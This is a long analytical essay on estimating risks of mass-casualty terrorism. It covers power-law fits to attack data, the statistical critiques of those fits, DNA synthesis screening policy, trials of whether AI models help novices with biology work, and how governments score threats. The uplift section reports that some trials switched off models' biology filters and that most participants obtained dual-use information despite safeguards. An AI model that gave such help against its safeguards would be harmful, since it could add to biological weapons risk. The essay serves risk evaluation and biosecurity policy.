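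The estimated chance of at least one such attack in the 40 years was 11% with the log-normal, 19% with the stretched exponential and 30% with the power law. It was 35% when they let the minimum size vary too, with a 90% confidence interval from 18% to 67%. They would have called the attack statistically unlikely if the chance had been below 1%. All the estimates were higher than that, so they concluded that it was not an outlier. For chemical and biological attacks alone, the estimate was 2.3%, because such attacks were rare at every size.

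An appendix to the paper has a simpler version that a reader can work through by hand. Of the attacks that kill at least 10 people, the share that kill at least *x* is

(*x* / 10)^−1.4,

where 1.4 is the exponent minus one. For 3,000 deaths this is 300^−1.4, or 0.00034. The database has 994 attacks that killed at least 10 people, so the expected number that kill 3,000 or more is 994 × 0.00034 = 0.34 in 40 years. The chance of none is *e*^−0.34, or 71%, which leaves a 29% chance of at least one. (For 2,749 deaths, the figure in the appendix is 32%.)

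The same formula gives an expected number for other sizes:

| Deaths in one attack | Expected in 40 years | Recorded, without 9/11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 50 | 104 | 102 |
| More than 100 | 40 | 33 |
| About 500 or more | 4 | 1 |
| 3,000 or more | 0.34 | 0 |

The match is very good up to 100 deaths. Beyond that there are too few attacks to tell whether the curve is right.

### The forecast for 2012 to 2021

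Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack of that size between 2012 and 2021. It depended heavily on how many deadly attacks there would be:

| Deadly attacks a year | Log-normal | Stretched exponential | Power law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 19% | 31% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 82% | 94% |

No single attack in those years killed that many people. Islamic State's campaign against the Yazidis in August 2014 led to thousands of deaths, but they were spread over several days and many villages, and historians treat the campaign as genocide.

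The middle row probably comes closest to what happened. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index* uses a dataset of more than 66,000 attacks since 2007, or about 3,500 a year, though not all were deadly. In the middle row, the chance of a decade without such an attack was 54% under the power law and 81% under the log-normal. The quiet decade therefore favours the log-normal by a factor of only 1.5, which is very weak evidence. A quiet decade would have been surprising only if there had been 10,000 deadly attacks a year.

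Deaths have fallen since then. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2025, 28% fewer than in 2024 and about half the peak of 10,882 in 2015. This was the lowest total since the series began in 2007. More than half of the deaths were in the Sahel, the region along the southern edge of the Sahara. Only one attack killed more than 100 people, compared with five in 2024.

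A single attack can change such totals a lot. Deaths rose to 8,654 in 2023, and Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October accounted for 1,150 of them. In Western countries deaths rose by 280% in 2025, from 15 to 57, and about half of the 57 died in two attacks, in New Orleans and at Bondi Beach in Sydney.

The number of attacks fell by 22% in 2025. If the pattern of sizes stays the same, a drop like that means 22% fewer very large attacks on average. But the Institute for Economics & Peace doubts that the improvement will last, citing the wars that began in early 2026 between Pakistan and Afghanistan and between Iran and the US and Israel. It also thinks that jihadists in the Sahel are killing fewer civilians because they want the support of people in territory they have recently taken.

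### What other statisticians objected to

*The Annals of Applied Statistics* printed the paper with six replies, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013). Several concerned the use of ordinary attacks to predict extreme ones. Reich and Porter compared this to using data on thunderstorms to draw conclusions about tropical storms. They fitted a more flexible curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, which can have a heavy tail, a light tail or a maximum size. The estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack was 9% when they used all attacks with more than 10 deaths, but close to zero when they used only the 33 attacks with more than 100.

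Mohler found something similar for explosives. Clauset and Woodard had estimated a 37% chance, but the power law fitted the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings badly. When Mohler fitted a separate slope to attacks with more than about 80 deaths, the estimate fell to 4%.

Other replies questioned whether attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Gill pointed out that the 40 years cover several eras of terrorism, with different groups and methods. The data also leave out plots that police foiled or attackers abandoned. Clauset and Woodard had already acknowledged this limitation in the paper, writing that their results assume historical levels of prevention. Schoenberg expected attacks to cluster as earthquakes do, and noted that it is often hard to say where one attack ends and the next begins. For example, the Institute for Economics & Peace counts the 7 October attack as one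 event, but under the older database's rules it would be many smaller ones.

The confidence intervals may also be too narrow. Cui and colleagues tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. A 90% interval should contain that answer 90% of the time, but in two of the six tests it did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard answered that flexible curves can fit chance variation rather than a real pattern, especially when a high minimum size leaves few attacks to fit. They preferred the power law partly because it was the only one of these curves with a published explanation of how terrorism might produce it. They agreed that statisticians had no settled way to choose the minimum size. Their warning about flexible curves is a good one, but 33 attacks are too few to establish either a light or a heavy tail, and the forecast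 for very large attacks depends on which is right.

### Extending the curve to 100,000 deaths

For 100,000 deaths, the formula gives a share of 10,000^−1.4, or 0.0000025. Multiplying by 994 gives 0.0025 attacks in 40 years, or about a 0.006% chance per year, which is one attack every 16,000 years.

This is a fragile number. The largest attack used to fit the curve killed about 500 people, so the calculation extends it to attacks 200 times as large. The exponent has an error of about 0.1 either way, which alone changes the result from 0.0025% to 0.016% a year. The choice of curve matters much more. The table applies Reich and Porter's fitted curves to the same question:

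| Curve | Attacks used | 9/11-sized attack in 40 years | 100,000 deaths, yearly chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power law, 10 deaths or more | 994 | 32% | 1 in 16,000 |
| Flexible, more than 10 | 853 | 9% | 1 in 250,000 |
| Flexible, more than 50 | 102 | 1% | 1 in 150 million |
| Flexible, more than 100 | 33 | Almost 0 | 0 |

The last curve has a maximum of about 3,350 deaths, so it gives any larger attack a probability of zero. All four curves come from the same database.

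Physical limits are a reason to think that the power law's figure is too high for conventional weapons. Mohler asked whether an attack with knives or guns could kill 10,000 or 100,000 people. If not, then above some size of attack, the probability must fall faster than the power law predicts. A power law has no upper limit, and this one gives a chance of about one in 100 billion a year that an attack will kill more people than are alive.

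The figure could be far too low because of self-spreading weapons. If small groups became able to start an epidemic, the likelihood of the largest attacks would depend on how the disease spreads, which can't be estimated from data on thousands of shootings and bombings.

### What a record without a catastrophe can rule out

No small actor killed 100,000 people in a single attack in the 58 years from 1968 to 2025. If the chance of such an attack had been 5% every year, the chance of seeing none in that period would have been about 5% (0.95^58 ≈ 0.05), so a constant yearly risk much above 5% is hard to believe. But the record hardly helps to choose between lower figures. At a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of seeing no such attack would have been 56%, and at 0.006% it would have been almost certain that none occurred.

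Even this limit assumes that the risk stayed constant. If a dangerous technology has been within reach for only ten years, the absence of a catastrophe in that time rules out only a yearly chance above about 26%. The people most likely to use it may also be missing from the record, since someone who wants humanity to end has little reason to carry out a small attack.

White, another of the six discussants, used the assassinations of American presidents to show how badly past rates can mislead. A forecaster in 1864 would have expected none in the next 40 years, because there had never been one, but assassins had killed three presidents by 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on the previous 40 years would have expected about five more in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

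Some writers have nonetheless used the record to estimate the risk of human extinction. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* describes fitting 111 types of distribution to past deaths from terrorism and finding an "astronomically low" risk. A comment posted under *Concepts of existential catastrophe* gives a figure of 4.35 × 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or about one in 230 trillion. These estimates depend on the assumption that future attacks will resemble past ones. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that this assumption is wrong, and the yearly risk would then be one in a thousand, that possibility alone adds a yearly risk of one in a billion, more than 200,000 times the comment's figure.

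The record is also more informative about armed organisations than about small groups. Jihadist organisations carried out or probably carried out all of the 20 deadliest attacks of 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace, and about half of those were assaults on soldiers. In Western countries, by contrast, lone attackers carried out 93% of the fatal attacks in the past five years.

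Past attacks are useful evidence about intent, at least among people with familiar political aims. But capability depends on future technology, as rosehadshar notes in *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (2022), and on how much skill people will still need to use it.

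## Experiments on biological tools and on AI help for novices

Experiments can show how much skill biology still requires, which the record of attacks cannot. Some show what trained scientists can now make. In others, beginners work in a laboratory or at a computer, some of them with an AI model, and researchers count how many succeed.

### What trained scientists can make

In 2018 the Canadian virologist David Evans and two colleagues reported that they had made horsepox virus using DNA ordered from a company. Horsepox is closely related to smallpox, though it is not known to make people ill. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep the virus. If a skilled team can build a virus of this kind without a sample, securing those laboratories protects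 the world less than it used to.

The project cost roughly $100,000, so money was not much of an obstacle. It is harder to judge how much skill the work required. Evans had worked on this family of viruses for decades, so his success is much stronger evidence about what experienced teams can do than about what anyone else can.

Companies charged more than $10 per DNA letter for a made-to-order gene around 2000, and they now charge less than 10 cents. The lower price helps with money and materials, two of the seven parts of accessibility.

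Two AI models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, have designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. The researchers first posted the results in September 2025, when Science News covered them in *AI generated its first working genome*, and the journal *Science* published them in August 2026. According to Kovac, in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried*, the models were trained on the genomes of more than 2 million bacteriophages, and the researchers gave them the genome of a well-studied bacteriophage as a template.

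Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that the researchers made 285 of the designs in the laboratory and 16 of them worked. Some killed bacteria better than the natural virus did. One success in 18 is impressive for a first attempt at whole genomes, but the researchers still had to make and test the 269 designs that failed. The template also has one of the smallest genomes known, with about 5,400 letters. The virus that causes Covid-19 has about 30,000 letters and infects far more complicated cells.

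The developers of the Evo models trained them without data on viruses that infect people. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University praised this precaution in *Science* but warned that other people might partly undo it. They said it was unclear how easy that would be. They also asked governments to require companies to screen synthetic DNA orders.

### Checking who buys DNA

A design on a computer is harmless until someone obtains the DNA, and most laboratories buy theirs, so the seller is a good place for a check. Gammack describes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* how DNA synthesis companies like his own screen orders. A company compares each order with a database of genetic sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to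 make the DNA.

Many companies follow a common screening protocol, but it is voluntary. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can take business from one that doesn't. Gammack therefore wants Congress to make screening compulsory. Companies rarely ask for regulation, but a universal rule would also help those that already pay for screening. Tests have found gaps in companies' screening.

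On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that tightens US rules on buying synthetic DNA and takes full effect in October 2027. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen orders with a tool approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

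The same policy covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. A machine must not run a job unless an approved screening tool has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves both covered and uncovered customers may choose to screen everyone, but NTI points out that nothing requires it to. A future administration could also revise the policy.

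Two bills in Congress would go further. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes the Senate bill, S. 3741, which Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen both orders and customers, whoever is paying. NTI wants Congress to merge it with the House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. A California bill proposes similar rules, but Gammack thinks differing state laws would be hard to administer.

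Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a European Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve before it becomes law. American rules may matter abroad even without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers would adopt them to keep selling to American customers.

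Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, set out goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They want more than 80% of companies that supply synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines that make it, to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry met the first goal, almost a fifth of companies could still skip one or both checks. Screening is the nearest thing in biology to guarding fissile material, but DNA cannot be controlled as tightly because thousands of laboratories need a steady supply for ordinary work.

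### A written test that AI models pass better than virologists

If DNA is cheap and designs are available, the remaining questions are how much skill a person still needs and whether an AI model can supply it. Researchers first tried to answer them with written tests.

The best-known benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025. It has 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in virology experiments. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, and the test-taker has to identify what might explain it. Specialists wrote the questions to cover know-how that people usually pick up from colleagues and cannot easily find with a search engine.

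Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions from their own specialties, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, scored 44% and did better than 94% of the experts.

The scoring is strict, so the experts' average of 22% is better than it sounds. Each question lists several statements, and a person gets credit only for marking every true one and none of the false ones. With six statements, someone who judges each correctly 78% of the time gets all six right on about 22% of questions (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.225). A score of 44% requires about 87% accuracy on each statement. The model did outperform the experts, but calling it "twice as good" would exaggerate its lead.

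Before this result, companies could offer reassurance by pointing out that their models did worse than experts on biology tests, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. Once models did better than experts, such tests could no longer rule out danger, but they couldn't establish it either, because no one had checked whether a beginner with such a model could do the work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

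The research organisation Active Site ran the largest trial so far of whether LLMs help beginners do laboratory biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

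The participants had five tasks, which together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring genetic material. The instructions gave only the goal of each task, so participants had to work out the steps and choose their materials from a list that included things they did not need. They could try as often as they liked, but they received only safety training.

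An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. The second group could search the web and watch videos, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before learning their group. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

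The researchers had announced in advance that success would mean finishing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, meaning the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79.

The other results were slightly better for AI, with the AI group succeeding more often in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also finished this task about six days sooner. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, which was statistically significant. However, excluding people who dropped out makes the two groups less comparable, and when researchers test several tasks, one may show a significant difference by chance.

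Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people start tasks and get further, but this progress rarely led to a finished result within eight weeks.

### What four successes against five can show

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains why the main result is so uncertain. Participants had to succeed at all three core tasks, and so few did that chance outcomes for one or two people could change the result. If two more people with AI had succeeded, the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it would have been 1.18, and AI would have looked mildly helpful. If two fewer had, the ratio would have been 0.39, and AI would have looked like a serious hindrance.

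The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had also expected much higher rates than the trial produced. Because success was so rare, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

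Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) They put the probability that AI helps at all at 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than the main result, but it uses much more of the evidence.

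The trial is more informative about the absolute gain. A standard calculation from the four and five successes gives an interval from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. METR gives 15 points as an example of a large effect that a future trial might find. The Active Site data make a gain that large very unlikely for these people and these models. But a 7-point gain, from 5% to 12%, would more than double the number of people who succeed. In a simple model with many capable people, doubling that number can nearly double the yearly chance of a catastrophe, as long as the chance is small to begin with.

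These results do not mean that 5% or 6% of novices could make a dangerous virus. Active Site provided the laboratory, the materials and a list of what was in stock. Participants did the tasks separately, some tasks were simpler than in real work, and nobody had to hide what they were doing. However, even without AI, beginners did better than expected at growing cells, which experts had thought would need a teacher. Experts can therefore overestimate or underestimate how hard a step is.

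### Fourfold gains on a computer

The other large trial of early 2026 had a very different outcome. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. The problems came from eight existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The longest allowed up to 13 hours of work.

People with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Virologists and other experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and novices with AI beat them on three. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could have dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards.

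The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The design has other weaknesses. Six of the eight tests were multiple-choice or short written tests, and only ten people took them. These ten alternated between working with and without AI, which removes differences in ability between the groups but makes the results depend heavily on ten individuals. Some participants in the trial had experience evaluating AI models, which would-be attackers may lack. A few participants found questions from two of the tests online. A ratio also does not show the starting accuracy, since going from 5% to 20% is a fourfold improvement that still leaves most answers wrong.

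The AI models often scored higher on their own than the novices who used them. Novices sometimes made the answers worse, perhaps by asking the wrong question or overruling good advice. If people learn to use the models better, or developers make them easier to use, novices could improve without any advance in the models.

### Why good answers did not produce good laboratory work

The two trials used models of about the same age, so model age does not explain the difference between 4.16 and 0.79. Physical skill may explain part of it. Someone growing cells has to keep them free of contamination and recognise by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that text did not. A lack of this tacit knowledge hampered past weapons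 programmes.

Novices also cannot use an answer as an expert would. Experts write test questions in technical language and include the details that matter, but a beginner may leave out a crucial detail and then fail to notice that the reply is wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that many tests also rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may miss the ambiguity of everyday lab results.

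In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could interpret images. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so extra use alone might not have helped. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

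A reanalysis published in November 2026 suggests that a further cause was that the models often gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. That task began with a choice that participants could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, so clumsy laboratory work looked like the main obstacle.

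The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had a workable plan. This raises the success rate at the hands-on stage from 21% under the original count to as high as 41% (12 of 29). If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished.

That is probably too optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. Rodriguez and some colleagues also work at SecureBio, which helped create the Virology Capabilities Test and so has an interest in whether such tests are meaningful. Their counts from the notebooks are still better evidence than the material requests, and they weaken the idea that hands-on skill is a barrier that advice cannot lower.

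### Newer models and later trials

The models in both trials date from mid-2025, and several generations have followed. Active Site's participants began with o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and received GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 avoid several of the mistakes that misled people in the trial and handle badly worded questions better. They reasonably expect a new trial to find more uplift, but they tested the models' advice and did not put new beginners in a laboratory.

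Such trials are slow and expensive. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run, according to METR, and developers released four leading models while it was under way. METR, one of whose researchers helped to lead the trial, proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests can be trusted. This plan would work only if developers can tighten safeguards after a release, which they cannot do once people have downloaded a model.

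*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials alongside the two large ones:

| Year | Participants | Setting | Result with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 15 teams | Written plans | No significant difference |
| 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed CBRN tasks | No significant difference |
| 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
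| 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | Better, but too few people to be sure |
| 2026 | 57 novices | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant difference in the main result |

None of the three laboratory trials found a clear effect on its main measure, but two of them were very small. On written and computer-based work, the effects have grown as models have improved. When the AI company Anthropic tested two models in 2025, people using the stronger one, Claude Opus 4, scored 2.53 times as high as people without AI, and people using the weaker one scored 1.70 times as high. Zhang and colleagues note that this result helped persuade Anthropic to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4.

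In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, people with doctorates in biology averaged 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% with the internet alone. AI can therefore help trained people with planning too, although the assessors did not consider even the best plan fully workable.

That matters because someone with training needs less help to become dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. The Active Site trial found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI help, but it had excluded people with much experience. A laboratory trial of trained people would be more relevant to someone like the suspected sender of the anthrax letters, but it would be harder to run.

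Newer models still have weaknesses in laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The agents interpreted past results well, but the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria for the next step. One-sentence hints improved the agents' choices, so they had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which working scientists reported using AI a great deal but getting less help from it in the laboratory than elsewhere.

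Governments have started to pay for more of this work. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the lab's two aims is to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

### Uplift compared with what?

Early warnings about AI and biology often rested on demonstrations in which a chatbot produced alarming information. In one classroom exercise, students got relevant facts from chatbots, but the exercise had no comparison group. Sceptics objected that the students might have found the same facts in a library or with a search engine. In their view, the risk that matters is the marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people could already do.

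The objection is sound, and researchers have largely accepted it. Both of the large 2026 trials compared AI with the internet. The Active Site result partly supports the sceptics, since five people completed the core tasks without any AI and the models did not clearly increase that number. But the fourfold gain on computer tasks was also measured against the internet, so the objection cannot explain it.

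A comparison with the internet is becoming harder to make because search engines now put AI summaries above their results. The researchers had to block these summaries to create an internet without AI, which few people outside a trial still use. Some developers now compare a new model with an existing one instead. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection tested whether its new model, Beam, gave novices more help than an existing model, Kimi K3, in writing a plan to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The participants had no laboratory. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers material uplift, but acknowledges that the sample was small and one result was an outlier.

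That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Two models can be equally helpful and both much better than the internet, so comparing them with each other cannot rule out uplift from either. Such comparisons also let the baseline rise with each release. If each new model helps people 15% more than the one before, every release looks like a small step, but after ten releases the help has quadrupled (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.05).

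AI can also have a small average effect but a large effect on a few people. Suppose it makes one novice in a hundred capable and does nothing for the rest. A group of 77 would have a 46% chance of including no such person (0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 0.46), and if it did include one, that extra success would hardly change the average. A million users would include 10,000 such people. A trial can put a much tighter bound on the average effect than on the effect on the most capable users, who are the most likely to succeed at something difficult.

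The sceptics can answer that the same reasoning would count against libraries, universities and YouTube, and that refusing biology questions hinders students and scientists. This is a good argument against restricting a model merely because someone might misuse it, but it does not show that the total risk is small. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it adds to the tools people already have, whereas a government deciding how much to spend on vaccines or DNA screening needs to know how many people could cause an epidemic with everything available to them. The results of a trial's internet-only group help to estimate that number.

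## How governments assess terrorist and state threats

Government analysts have evidence that outside researchers rarely see, such as intercepted messages, informants' reports and satellite images, but they still have to assess attacks that have never happened. Their methods range from carefully worded opinions to computer models with thousands of probabilities.

### Intent, capability and the word "probably"

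An intelligence assessment usually starts with intent and capability. Speeches, recruitment and orders to followers are evidence of intent, while purchases, trained staff and tests are evidence of capability. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, drew on this distinction when he took questions after his annual speech in October 2026. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports him saying that many terrorists had long wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons but had not found them easy to get. On that view, many terrorists already have the intent, and the danger depends mostly on whether they gain the capability.

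Analysts then have to express how likely they think something is. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The American and British governments have since given such words fixed meanings:

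| American term | Probability | British term | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probably | 55–80% | Likely, probably | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
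| Almost certainly | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

In October 2026, the British prime minister told Parliament that a scare at an airbase used by the US military was "highly likely" to have been coordinated in Iran, CNA reported. If he was using the government's official probability scale, he meant a probability of 80–90%.

Some evidence suggests that analysts use these scales well. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts against what happened. The forecasts were well calibrated and, if anything, too cautious, but they concerned fairly ordinary political and military events. The scales are of little use for catastrophes because the lowest step covers every probability up to 5%. An analyst who thinks an attack has a 4% chance and one who thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance would both call it remote. Official warnings about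 new technology also often use words such as "could" and "may", which are not on the scales.

Agencies also mean different things by "biological threat". At the 2022 workshop that the National Academies summarised, participants said that American counterterrorism agencies look only at attacks by non-state actors, while those working on non-proliferation also include natural outbreaks and accidents. Two agencies could therefore rank the same threat differently even if they agree on the facts.

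### Britain's risk register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It covers 87 risks and 8 linked scenarios, from floods to nuclear accidents. A companion document, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), explains how officials score the risks.

The UK government begins by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. It then scores the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The impact score runs from "minor" to "catastrophic" and depends on the worst effects across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. In an earlier version of this process, described in an internal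 document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a central unit sent each department a spreadsheet to fill in, and groups of experts on subjects such as CBRN weapons, economics and human behaviour checked the evidence.

The 2026 guide gives a pandemic from an unknown disease a 5–25% likelihood and a catastrophic impact. It lists three CBRN attack scenarios among the most significant risks and rates one of them as catastrophic but less likely than the pandemic. It places a terrorist attack in a public place in the highest likelihood band.

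The chart is easy to misread because officials assess accidents and natural disasters over five years but attacks over only two, on the grounds that malicious threats change faster. In the 2023 register, the likelihood was 5–25% for a pandemic and 1–5% for a large CBRN attack, The Record reported at the time. If the yearly risk stays constant, 1–5% over two years is equivalent to about 2.5–12% over five. The attack's five-year range therefore overlaps with the pandemic's, although the chart makes the attack look about five times less likely.

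The impact scale also has a ceiling. The 2023 edition rated any event that killed more than 1,000 people in Britain as catastrophic, so an attack that killed 1,500 would have had the same impact score as the pandemic scenario, which involved up to 840,000 deaths. Leaving out highly unlikely extremes hides even more, because a heavy-tailed risk can do much of its harm in those cases. This approach is sensible for officials deciding how many hospital beds to plan for, but it makes the register a poor guide to whether a small group could kill a million people.

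Covid-19 showed that officials had been right to worry about pandemics but had greatly underestimated the worst case for new diseases other than influenza. The 2017 register listed pandemic influenza as a leading risk but put the worst case for other new infectious diseases at about 100 deaths. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

The chart doesn't show AI as a separate risk. The government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, like climate change, and assesses it by a different method, so readers can't use the register to compare it with a pandemic. Officials must still consider how AI affects the risks on the chart, and the guide says AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier for more people to launch.

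### A model that came from reactor safety

In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years, to help the government decide how to divide its spending among vaccines, detectors and other defences. The department's first full assessment, in 2006, used a large computer model to rank 28 disease agents and toxins by how many deaths terrorists could be expected to cause with them.

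The model was an "event tree", which splits an attack into steps, each with several possible outcomes. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of attempting an attack, a 50% chance of making what it needs and a 20% chance of avoiding the police. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance that the attack takes place. If it would kill 1,000 people on average, that branch adds 10 expected deaths to the total. The department's tree had 17 stages, some for the attackers' choices and others for chances to detect or stop them. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* reports that the calculation for a single agent could include up to 192,928 scenarios.

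Experts supplied the probabilities because there had been too few attacks to calculate them from data. The computer then ran the calculation 500 times for each agent, drawing slightly different probabilities each time, to show how uncertain the result was.

DHS had borrowed the method from studies of nuclear reactor safety. Engineers use event trees to work out how failures of pumps, valves and power supplies could combine to cause an accident. They can test a pump thousands of times, and a pump does not look for weaknesses to exploit, as terrorists do.

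### The 2008 critique

The National Research Council reviewed the model at the department's request. Its 2008 report, subtitled *A Call for Change*, said that treating terrorists' decisions as random events was a fundamental mistake, because terrorists can watch what defenders do and change their plans. Analysts should therefore use terrorists' aims and the defences they face to work out how likely each method is to be chosen, rather than have experts fix the probabilities in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Homeland Security's Risk Assessment Methodology* had already named terrorists' ability to adapt and the lack of past attacks to learn from as two main obstacles to measuring the risk.

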